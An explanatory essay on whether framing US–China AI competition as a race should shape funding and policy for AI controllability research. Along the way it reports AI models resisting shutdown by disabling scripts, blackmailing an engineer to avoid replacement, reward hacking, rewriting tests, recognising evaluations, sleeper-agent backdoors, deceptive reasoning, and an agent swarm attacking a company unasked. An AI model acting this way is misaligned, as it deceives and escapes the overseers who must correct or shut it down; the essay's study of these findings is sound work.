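# Whether framing AI development as a race should shape controllability research funding and policy

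## What controllability research is, and what calling AI a race claims

Controllability research studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their operators intend, stay within authorised limits, and accept correction or shutdown. Some of its advocates ask governments to fund more of it, arguing that a rival country, usually China, might master the problem first. That request relies on race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country will win and the others will lose. Other people who want AI under human control think the framing is wrong or harms the research. The debate mainly concerns the United States and China, and dates from about 2017, when China's government published a national plan for AI.

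Much controllability research exists because developers train modern AI systems on data and rewards instead of writing out rules for them, and then have to find out what the systems have learned. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. Because the feedback rewarded the appearance of grasping, the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked to the watchers like a successful grasp. Alignment is the part of controllability research that tries to correct such failures by giving systems the goals and behaviour their developers intend.

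The gap is harder to close when the system knows more than the people who rate it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a proposed remedy called debate. A second system, often a copy of the first, criticizes the first system's answer, and a human supervisor who could not have assessed the answer alone judges whether it withstands the criticism. Researchers can test such methods on tasks where the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, and have the expert grade the result.

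Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings instead of its answers. It can help when models recognise that they are being tested. According to CNAS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be undergoing a test over 80 per cent of the time in some tests for misbehaviour, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal components associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the test.

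Some controllability research tests the safeguards around a model instead of trying to change the model's goals. In a control evaluation, a team of people acts as a model that is working against its operators. The team gets the access the model would have, such as to email or code repositories, and looks for ways to cause harm that the safeguards miss.

Controllability research is part of the wider field of AI safety, whose boundaries are disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation, though in practice many researchers reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Controllability is narrower than safety on either view, because a system can follow its operator perfectly and still do great harm if the operator wants it to. "Alignment"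 also has a wider sense, which covers whether a system's effects on society are good, but only the narrow sense matters for the argument about races.

### Why firms may underfund it

A firm pays for research when it expects to get its money back. Let B be a project's total benefit to everyone, s the share of that benefit the firm captures, and C the cost. The firm goes ahead if s × B is greater than C, but the project is worth doing for society if B is greater than C. Firms therefore skip worthwhile projects when C is greater than s × B. Suppose, for illustration, that a method for detecting deceptive answers would cost $10 million and be worth $50 million, of which the firm that developed it would keep $8 million. Society as a whole would gain $40 million after costs, but the firm would lose $2 million, so it would not fund the work.

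Several things probably make s small here. Rivals can copy a published method, and the people an accident would hurt are often not customers. Customers also cannot easily reward a careful developer because, as CNAS points out, outsiders have trouble assessing whether its alignment work is adequate. The same paper argues that competition will make it hard for a manager to justify moving scarce staff and computing power to problems that may arise later, because hundreds of billions of dollars in company valuations depend on visible measures of model quality.

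For some problems s is close to zero. For instance, there has been little research on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave, and a firm that sells office software earns nothing from finding out. Military users also need a system that will keep secrets and deceive an adversary when authorised to, but only then. Developers have mostly pursued a different goal, training their models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

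But firms have commercial reasons to do some of this work. Customers don't want a coding assistant that rewrites tests to make its faulty program appear to pass, and CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on what they can use AI for. Any shortfall is therefore likely to be in work far from products. CNAS infers a shortfall from incentives rather than measuring one, so its recommendation is modest. It says federal research agencies, such as the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, should look for promising topics that firms neglect.

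This reasoning would support public funding even if only one country had AI. Race framing adds further reasons, which need to be examined separately.

### Four claims in one word

People who call AI development a race may be making any of four claims:

1. Countries are in fact racing.
2. The winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority so great that its holder could dominate all rivals.
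3. Control of AI is itself something that a country can win.
4. Race language is a good way to obtain money for controllability research.

Whether countries are racing depends on what their governments and firms are trying to do, and for China the evidence is mixed. China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. But according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by a US research organisation, some people in Washington speak of a "race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), while discussion in Beijing is less abstract and concentrates on economic and industrial uses. The State Council's "AI+" policy, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*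 (2025), fits that description of Beijing, with targets for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Chinese AI policy also observes that the government has widened access to computing power and data and has not put key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington institute that studies China, argues instead that Beijing pursues frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption together and sees each as helping the other. These sources agree that the two countries compete but not that they are heading for the same end point, and without a shared end point "race" describes the competition only loosely.

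To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to turn better AI into overwhelming power before anyone caught up. RAND expects China to remain at least a close second to the United States, which, if that is right, leaves little time to do so. A weaker claim is also easy to mistake for this one. CNAS writes of a "decisive edge", but the capabilities it has in mind are long autonomous operation, sophisticated cyber operations, autonomous research and development, and strategic planning. A country could lead in all of them and still not dominate its rivals.

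The same CNAS paper treats control as something a country can win at, and predicts that the edge will go to whoever can field systems they can rely on. The reasoning is that agencies now restrict AI by limiting the data it sees, giving it no authority to carry out decisions, and often keeping it in isolated test environments. Each restriction makes the AI less useful, so a country with good grounds to trust its systems could gain by lifting the restrictions sooner. But this would put it ahead of a rival only if the rival didn't gain the same grounds at about the same time, either because the methods didn't spread or because the rival was slower to apply them. Someone can also believe firmly in the race and still give control a lower priority. The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, accepted "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

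The claim about money is a prediction about politicians and voters. It could be true even if no race existed, and a real race wouldn't guarantee it, since a legislature alarmed about China might buy data centres and missiles instead of funding controllability research. Advocates who make this claim tend to make the others too, as in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article that urged alignment spending by framing it as a contest with China.

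A congressional budget analyst can be convinced that the United States and China are racing to develop AI and still, without contradiction, expect the loser to catch up within a year, so that nobody gains a decisive advantage. She can also expect any good control method to be published in a paper and to work just as well in China. And she can suspect that talk of China would bring money to chip factories and almost none to controllability research.

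### What "controllable" means in Chinese policy

Chinese officials often call for "controllable" (可控, *kekong*) AI. The Chinese word has at least three uses, which differ in what is under control and who controls it. An English reader could therefore easily take these calls as a sign that China is trying to win at controllability research when they may mean something else.

The 2017 plan from China's State Council, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, is a useful test because both the original and a full translation are available. The Chinese word for "controllable" occurs three times in the original, and DigiChina's English translation has "controllable" in the same three places. The first passage lists risks to jobs, law, social ethics, privacy and international norms, and calls for AI's "safe, reliable, and controllable development". The second calls for China to lead in theory and technology while keeping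 applications "secure and controllable". In the third, officials are to watch AI's near-term effects on employment and long-term effects on social ethics, so that its development stays within secure and controllable bounds.

The translation gets the word itself right, but the English around it can mislead. "Safe" in the first passage and "secure" in the other two both translate 安全 (*anquan*), so the English suggests a distinction that the Chinese lacks. The English of the third passage also omits the verb 规制, "to regulate". In the Chinese, the state regulates AI's development into a controllable range. None of the three passages refers to controlling a model's goals or behaviour. The plan does include some relevant research topics, such as more interpretable machine learning and methods for testing the safety of algorithms. It also lists "robot alienation" (机器人异化) among the problems for international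 study, without explaining the phrase. Together, this is weak evidence of a national effort to master alignment in 2017.

A different phrase, 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), means "independent and controllable" and refers to supply chains free of foreign dependence. It does not appear in the 2017 plan, though the plan does record China's weakness in high-end chips and other components. RAND reports that Xi Jinping called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software at a Communist Party Politburo meeting in April 2025. He was talking about self-reliance, though the English phrase can sound like a machine that governs itself. US export controls had cut China off from advanced chips, and Beijing was backing domestic substitutes. A quotation about control from that meeting may therefore have nothing to do with safety, although Xi also asked there for AI to develop in a "beneficial,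 safe, and fair" direction, in the translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

Control can also mean political control over what AI systems tell people and what people say online. The Jamestown Foundation describes Beijing as binding advanced models to the Party-state's system of government, which affects how firms align, deploy and export them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, the Party loosens its hold on technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. Political control and controllability research use some of the same methods. For example, developers can use the same training and output filters to stop a model from helping a bomb-maker or from discussing a banned subject. A country could become very good at censoring its models and learn something useful about stopping them from giving dangerous help, but this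 would not show that its models accept shutdown.

Control over a system's behaviour, the meaning closest to the English term, entered Chinese policy later. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) finds a first hint in September 2021, when an expert committee of the science ministry issued non-binding guidance calling for AI to be "always under human control". The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 goes further. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reported in November 2025 that it adds a principle on preventing loss of control and requires ultimate human control and value alignment. However, in a passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes, the framework applies "loss of control" to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists might obtain. This is a danger of misuse, which even a perfectly obedient model could pose.

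In 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and spoke of laws, monitoring and emergency response. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an advocacy group that chose statements because they suggest China would cooperate. Other official statements leave the meaning of "controllable" open. The "AI+" policy lists 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") among its general requirements without naming what is to be controllable. Officials at an internet conference in Wuzhen spoke of reaching "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI through legal limits, ethics guidelines and technical standards (China Daily, 2025). These statements are reasonable evidence that Chinese leaders now worry about AI escaping human control, but poor evidence that China is racing to solve the problem first. Evidence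 of a race would appear in laboratories, budgets and published results.

Four positions follow from accepting some of these claims and rejecting others. Some advocates want governments to fund controllability research to win the race, while others think a lead in capability must come first. Opponents of race framing argue that it damages the safety work it is meant to get funded, and a fourth group would share control methods with rivals. The four groups disagree about whether the research benefits the country that pays for it, whether it makes a race safer, and whether race language attracts funding for it.

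## The case for funding controllability research to win the race

The clearest statement of this position is Rosenblatt's *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control* (2025), an opinion article that the *Wall Street Journal* published in June of that year. The argument has three premises:

1. Current AI models sometimes resist human control.
2. Work on controlling models also makes them more useful.
3. China already treats control as a strategic matter.

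Rosenblatt concludes that Washington and the private sector should "race to fund alignment research", and expects whoever makes the next breakthrough to dominate the AI economy. In December 2025, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) made three specific requests of the US government in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, also published in the *Journal*.

Judd Rosenblatt is chief executive of AE Studio, a company that builds AI products for clients and does alignment research, and Cameron Berg is a research director there. The company might receive some of the money they ask for. The newspaper printed their job titles under the articles. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their facts, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

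### Do current models resist control?

Rosenblatt opens with a test by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. Its researchers gave each model a set of simple maths problems and told it partway through that its computer would shut down. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish. According to Rosenblatt, OpenAI's o3 model blocked the shutdown in most runs when the researchers had not told it to allow one, and in a small share of runs when they had. Palisade's report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, and TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* support these figures.

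Rosenblatt does not report how much the models differed. Several from other developers complied every time the researchers told them to allow shutdown, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus never resisted at all. But in Rosenblatt's second example, Anthropic's researchers told Claude 4 Opus that another system would replace it and gave it fictitious emails suggesting that the lead engineer was having an affair. In most runs it used the emails to blackmail the engineer. Resistance therefore seems to depend a good deal on the situation.

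Rosenblatt also overstates the cause when he writes that o3 concluded that staying alive would help it achieve its other goals. In the discussion below their report, Palisade's researchers said they did not find a survival drive a good explanation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* similarly found, from Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's test, that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

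However, clearer instructions do not always work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), Palisade's larger study of thirteen models, found that some interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Oddly, models were less likely to obey that instruction in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

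*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some current models resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future models will do so even when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The paper doubts that existing tests support the second claim, and suggests that most of the results from Schlatter and colleagues' less resistant models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

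Rosenblatt's case for funding depends only on the weaker claim that developers can't tell in advance which instructions a model will obey. If so, their customers have a reason to want better methods, whether models disobey because of a survival drive or a habit of finishing tasks. CNAS takes a similar view of the blackmail test. It accepts that critics had good reason to call the scenario unrealistic, but argues that failure in a contrived setting still limits what a developer can promise about other settings. It also cites tests on realistic conversations, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes told users things that its own written reasoning contradicted.

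### If control work pays, why should the government fund it?

Rosenblatt's main example of useful control work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. He credits it with turning an existing model into ChatGPT and adding trillions of dollars to the value of AI. But if alignment research is this profitable, firms should be willing to pay for it themselves, which weakens the case for public funding.

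Rosenblatt and Berg address this in their second article, arguing that private laboratories work towards commercial performance and leave some security problems unsolved, so the government should pay for those. Their examples include finding hidden behaviour that an adversary could trigger and building shutdown mechanisms that a model can't bypass. This is a better argument for public funding, but it makes RLHF a poor guide to what the money would achieve, because RLHF was the sort of research that firms were willing to fund and the government would be funding research that they neglect.

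To win a race through controllability research, a country must also keep its discoveries from its rivals. Rosenblatt and Berg report that most major laboratories have adopted techniques meant to make AI more aligned. They offer this as evidence that the techniques improve products, but it is also evidence that the techniques spread. They warn that Chinese intelligence has penetrated American AI laboratories, citing a former Google engineer whom prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets. If spies can take the designs of capable models, they can presumably take the methods for controlling them too. An advocate who wants an exclusive American advantage therefore needs to ask for much tighter security along with research funding.

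### The $8.2 billion fund

Rosenblatt's most striking claim in the June article is that China announced an $8.2 billion fund "dedicated to centralized AI control research" in January 2025. If this were true, China would have made a very large public commitment to solving the problem first.

China's 60 billion yuan AI fund is an investment fund for the AI industry. Its registered business is private equity investment, investment management and asset management (Global Times, *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations*, 2025). *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that almost all the money came from the third phase of China's state semiconductor fund. It also quotes Zhang Jianhua, a planning official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, who described a 13-year fund that would "invest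 early, invest small" in computing power, algorithms, data and applications.

Other official descriptions agree with his. *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025) reports that the ministry's chief engineer presented the fund in April 2025 as a way to speed up investment in AI infrastructure and advanced technologies. The following January, China Daily (2026) reported that a vice-minister had called it a "national AI industry investment fund" at a press conference. RAND describes it as an AI fund for start-ups. None of these accounts mentions control research. The fund's remit is broad enough that it might buy a stake in a company selling safety tools, but that would not make it a fund dedicated to control research.

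Rosenblatt gives no source for his description. The mistake may have come from the Chinese phrase for "independent and controllable" technology, but this is a guess. The phrase refers to self-reliance, which would suit a fund financed by a semiconductor programme.

In the December article, Rosenblatt and Berg correctly call it the National AI Industry Investment Fund. They do not mention the earlier description, and they still present the fund as a sign that China is "moving systematically" while American defence procurement treats alignment as an afterthought. But the fund is for computing power, data and applications, so by their own standard it shows China investing in capability, much like the Pentagon AI contracts they criticise for buying "raw AI firepower" without a comparable investment in control.

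The remaining evidence about China is weaker. Rosenblatt says that the 2017 national plan ties controllability to geopolitical power. He and Berg say that Chinese policy has since emphasised AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and that Chinese military strategists want AI to remain under command. Any government or army would want these things, whether or not it was paying for the research needed to achieve them. Rosenblatt also mentions reports that Ernie, a model that the Chinese company Baidu designed to follow "core socialist values", beat ChatGPT on certain Chinese-language tasks. Ernie may have done so because Baidu trained it on more or better Chinese text, so the result is little evidence of the value of alignment.

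### The argument without the fund

Without the fund, neither article offers more than a little direct support for the premise that China treats control research as a strategic priority. American officials lose a reason to think they are behind, as well as the only spending benchmark in either article.

One could also try to argue that if China is spending little on controllability research, the United States might gain a lead cheaply. This version of the race argument doesn't require a Chinese programme, but it depends even more on American discoveries staying in America, because the entire benefit over China comes from having something China lacks.

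How much the race matters to a funding decision depends on what the control method would be worth without a race. Suppose a $100 million programme has a one-in-ten chance of producing a method that American users would value at $2 billion, whatever China did. The expected benefit is $200 million, which justifies the programme even without a race. If the method were worth only $500 million, the expected benefit would be $50 million, and getting the method before China would have to add another $50 million in expected benefit to cover the cost. If the programme raised the chance of being first by five percentage points, being first would have to be worth at least $1 billion. Being first would be worth almost nothing if China got the method as soon as American users did. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that race framing could change decisions about expensive or doubtful projects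 and matters much less for those that would clearly pay for themselves.

Rosenblatt and Berg's second article also makes a better argument about China, treating it as an attacker. This argument could hold even if China did no controllability research. They note that the hacking campaigns known as Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon compromised American telecommunications and targeted critical infrastructure, and argue that the same adversaries could exploit weaknesses in military AI. They add that the government may have little time to prepare, since leaders of frontier laboratories expected at the time to have systems matching human experts in every field within 12 to 18 months. Once models design their successors and run important infrastructure, Rosenblatt and Berg expect the government to be fixing faults after adversaries have found them, as it does in cybersecurity.

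### The three requests

Rosenblatt and Berg first ask the government to fund neglected alignment research directly, as it has funded cryptography and semiconductor security. They do not name a sum or say how officials should identify a neglected topic. The comparison with cryptography is reasonable, though, because the government had its own need for secure codes and could not rely on commercial demand to supply them.

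Next, they want major Defense Department AI contracts to require alignment work. Companies would have to devote computing power to interpretability, verifiable shutdown protocols, keeping a model's long-term objectives stable, and eliminating "sleeper agents", which are models that behave normally until a particular trigger sets off harmful behaviour. The Pentagon has some leverage, since it was negotiating AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The requirement would also get companies to do the work without a new research agency.

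Checking that a company had used the computing power would be easier than checking that it had solved the problem. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained sleeper agents. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and their hidden behaviour survived further safety training. A contract could therefore require a company to search for sleeper agents, but nobody could use those tests to certify that there were none.

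A badly written contract could make deception harder to detect. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can sometimes catch a plan to deceive there. CNAS warns that if the government penalises models for showing deceptive reasoning, developers may train them to stop showing it while the underlying tendency remains. Contracts that reward developers for searching for faults and reporting them seem safer than contracts that reward a clean result.

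The last of the three requests, and the least developed, is for special AI research zones on federal land, with alignment requirements from the start. Rosenblatt and Berg do not say what the requirements would be, who would enforce them, or why the zones need federal land. Perhaps the government could offer sites for data centres with conditions attached, but it can already attach conditions to contracts and grants.

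### Other ways to make the case

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, had made a related argument the year before. Its *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) starts with the harm a misaligned system could do to its owner. Such a system, when told to attack an enemy's servers, might attack its owner's instead if that were the easiest way to gain control of its reward. The Center compares such a system to a missile that explodes on the launch pad.

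The Center expects the danger to grow with capability. A system that could do ten years of military research in a few months would know more than the people who rate its answers, and it might pretend to accept their guidance until it was deployed. A country that built such a system first without solving alignment would have weakened itself.

This argument holds whether or not China is good at controllability research, and it gives a country reason to want control methods even if every rival has them. But the Center goes too far when it says it would not matter if China "beats" the United States to a misaligned system. One of its own examples is a misaligned AI that releases a plague. A plague that began in China could reach the United States, so Americans have good reason to care whether a Chinese developer can control its systems.

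The Center also differs from Rosenblatt in recommending strong safety precautions and mandatory third-party evaluations for the most advanced models rather than research money. If a company had to show an outside evaluator that it could control a model, it would have to pay for much of the necessary research itself. Someone who accepts that control is essential to national power could therefore prefer regulation to public funding. In an earlier post, the Center argued for better cybersecurity on the grounds that research spending achieves little if rivals can steal the results.

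Rosenblatt himself has made the case with a very different picture of China. In *How Trump can make AI safe*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal commentary from around the time Donald Trump returned to office, he called for an alignment programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme would greatly increase funding for neglected approaches and pursue many unconventional ones at once, to improve the chance that one worked. He argued that unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as Chinese-built AI would, and that without alignment the United States would merely win a race to a technology it could not control.

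But Rosenblatt described China as a follower that copied Western advances and had not invested enough in computing to compete. He mentioned some evidence that Xi Jinping was an "AI doomer", and urged the United States to avoid forcing China to see AI as a zero-sum race. In the June 2025 article, he wrote that China had a huge control programme and that the United States was in a "new space race". He may have changed his mind, since Chinese models were closing the gap with American ones by then, according to RAND. Still, he wanted more alignment research in both pieces, so his recommendation seems to rest mainly on the dangers and benefits of AI, with competition from China as a reason to act quickly.

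One weakness of the comparison with the Manhattan Project is that the bomb's designers could test one by exploding it. CNAS observes that alignment science still offers few reliable signs of whether existing efforts are sufficient, so researchers in a large alignment programme might not know when they had succeeded, even with more money.

### The recommendations in "Off Target"

The CNAS working paper *Off Target* is the most detailed of these proposals and relies least on rivalry. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported it, and CNAS says it keeps editorial control of its work.

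The paper also explains more clearly why agencies should treat misalignment separately from ordinary unreliability. An unreliable system usually improves as it becomes more capable, but a misaligned one may get better at doing the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one throughout training, so no test under the original conditions would have exposed the mistake. A military system might similarly learn to win tactical engagements while ignoring the risk of escalation.

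Two of CNAS's eight recommendations concern staff. Federal agencies should employ people who understand alignment, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier AI, should study problems such as strategic deception and covert communication by models. The government should also be able to bring in technical experts quickly during a crisis. It could prepare by clearing them for secret work in advance and keeping them on standby through its existing contracts with developers.

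Three recommendations concern testing. Agencies should build realistic copies of national security systems for testing models, similar to the cyber ranges where people practise attacks and defences on closed networks. They should run control evaluations of the AI they use for sensitive work. They should also use their purchasing to support several independent evaluators, because developers have conflicts of interest and different evaluators miss different faults.

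CNAS also suggests that agencies using AI for sensitive work consider buying from at least two independent developers. If every agency used the same model, one fault could affect all of them, and no independent model of similar ability would be available to check its work. CNAS recommends developing cryptographic methods that would let a company prove claims about how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets. Inspecting the finished model is not enough, because some faults introduced during training are hard to find and perhaps impossible to reverse.

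CNAS makes only one general request for research funding, in its eighth recommendation, which is that federal research agencies support alignment topics that firms neglect. It gives no figure and notes that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan already recommended investment in interpretability, control and robustness. Some of the testing work would also help agencies carry out existing law. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and the intelligence community to set standards for testing models before it buys them.

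China is a small part of CNAS's argument. CNAS begins by noting that Beijing sees AI as a chance to disrupt American military superiority, and that the Chinese military wants to use large language models in its command and intelligence systems. It returns to competition only in the conclusion, where it predicts that whoever can rely on their AI systems will have the decisive edge. In between, it discusses adversaries mostly because they might tamper with American models or confuse them in battle.

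All eight recommendations would still make sense without these passages. An agency that uses AI to analyse intelligence needs to know whether the analysis is honest, whatever China is doing. The proposal for proving how a company trained a model also has a cooperative use, since CNAS hopes it would let the United States credibly assure other countries about its own AI development.

Rivalry adds a reason to fund controllability research. An agency that distrusts an AI system can normally wait for it to improve, and loses little by waiting if nobody else is using such systems. But if a rival's forces are already gaining an advantage from theirs, the agency may have to choose between falling behind and deploying a system it can't trust. Controllability research offers a way out of that choice, even if the rival has made no progress on control and is simply willing to take the risk.

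## The case for keeping a lead first

Better control methods are one way to avoid choosing between falling behind and deploying a system that nobody can trust. Another is a lead large enough to allow waiting without falling behind. Some people who want the United States to stay ahead of China want the lead because it would leave time to work on safety. Others think there is no time to spare and see demands for safety as the main threat to the lead.

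### A lead as time to spend

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known early version of this argument in his essay series "Situational Awareness" (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress about ten years of progress into one or less. Developers would then have to quickly align systems far more capable than themselves. A country a year or two ahead could give up part of its lead to move computing power to alignment, but a country two months ahead could not. He also thought American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal the lead.

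Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He is also concerned because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

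Amodei proposes pacing, or slowing frontier development so that safeguards and outside testing can keep up, while companies continue to train models. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

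He proposes three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic has committed to do this whether or not others follow. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

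Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance centre GovAI, quotes the passage in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. He asks Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Anthropic also gives a political reason for wanting democracies in front. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that advanced AI could remove that limit.

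These measures would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. This is a good reason to want governments to set the limits, but it doesn't show whether the limits are needed.

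A larger difficulty is that Amodei wants a year or two, but most estimates put the US lead at six to nine months. If he is right that the lead limits how much time democracies can gain on their own, they could not gain even one year without a wider lead or an agreement with China.

A short pause is also more useful if many researchers are ready to work during it. Suppose an alignment problem needs 600 researcher-months of work that people can do in parallel. Fifty researchers would take a year, which is longer than the lead, but a hundred would take six months. A government could not train the other fifty after the pause began. Anyone who wants a lead so that they can use it for safety work should therefore support public spending on controllability research now, as well as on security against theft. Amodei's three steps don't include such a programme, but they are compatible with one.

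### Safety demands as a threat to the lead

In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, dismissed as superstition the idea that AI might develop its own goals. He thought the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI, so he argued that American companies should build AI as fast as they could.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has argued that the US should protect its lead because it is short. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an edited podcast from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, quotes him as saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". Amodei could accept the same figure but would be willing to give up some of that lead, whereas Sacks wants to keep all of it.

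Trump took Sacks's side the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

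The case for keeping a lead first is strong if a small lead can turn into lasting power over everyone else. Slowing down would then risk an irreversible loss to guard against accidents that may never happen. But in his slogan, Trump assumes a decisive strategic advantage without giving a reason to expect one. Even if the winner gained that advantage, it would need to control the AI system that provided it, as the Center for AI Policy argued.

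Trump and Sacks oppose delay, and paying for research need not cause any. A grant to study interpretability might draw a few good researchers away from capability work, but it would not stop a training run. CNAS noted that the Trump administration's own AI plan recommended such research. People who share Sacks's worry could therefore support public spending on controllability research, especially where it makes AI more useful, while opposing mandatory tests and pauses. Andreessen's version of the argument offers less support for such spending, because if AI cannot develop goals of its own, the only reason left to fund control research is that it might improve reliability.

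Trump has not always put the lead first either. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he kept export controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China others, such as Nvidia's H200, which Beijing has avoided buying. It also reports that his administration avoided harsher measures against smuggling and distillation, and that Washington feared China would restrict rare earth exports. At least on chips, Amodei is stricter about preserving the lead than Trump, who accuses people like Amodei of endangering it.

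### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want the United States to compete with China but think a bid for dominance would be dangerous. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI when they wrote. Their strategy has three parts:

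- **Deterrence.** If one state tries to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) in order to dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They might use cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
- **Nonproliferation.** States track advanced chips, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and require safeguards against misuse, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.
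- **Competitiveness.** States make their own AI chips, adopt AI in their economies and armed forces, and set legal rules for AI agents.

Loss of control matters to deterrence because a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, which gives rivals a reason to sabotage the system. But a state that kept control of a superintelligence would also threaten its rivals, so they would still have a reason to sabotage it. Controllability research could therefore remove only one of the two motives for an attack. It might strengthen the other if rivals came to believe that the leader could safely use its system against them.

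Controllability research has a modest place in the strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues put loss of control in the nonproliferation chapter, beside malicious use, and discuss aligning AI agents under competitiveness. They class making current AI systems follow instructions as a "tame" problem, with clear boundaries and criteria for success, and steering a population of AI systems that are rapidly improving one another as a "wicked" one, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. They conclude that managing AI risk is not primarily a technical challenge. An official who followed them would fund controllability research but not expect it to replace intelligence work, chip tracking or agreed rules about escalation.

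"Superintelligence Strategy" also conflicts with Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead. If mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works as the paper describes, a rival that sees the United States pulling far ahead may attack before it is too late. A lead could provide time for safety work only while the rival tolerated it.

### How large is the lead?

Estimates of the US lead depend on the measure used. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from late 2026, cites the research organisation Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. The article adds roughly two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers computing power a more important measure.

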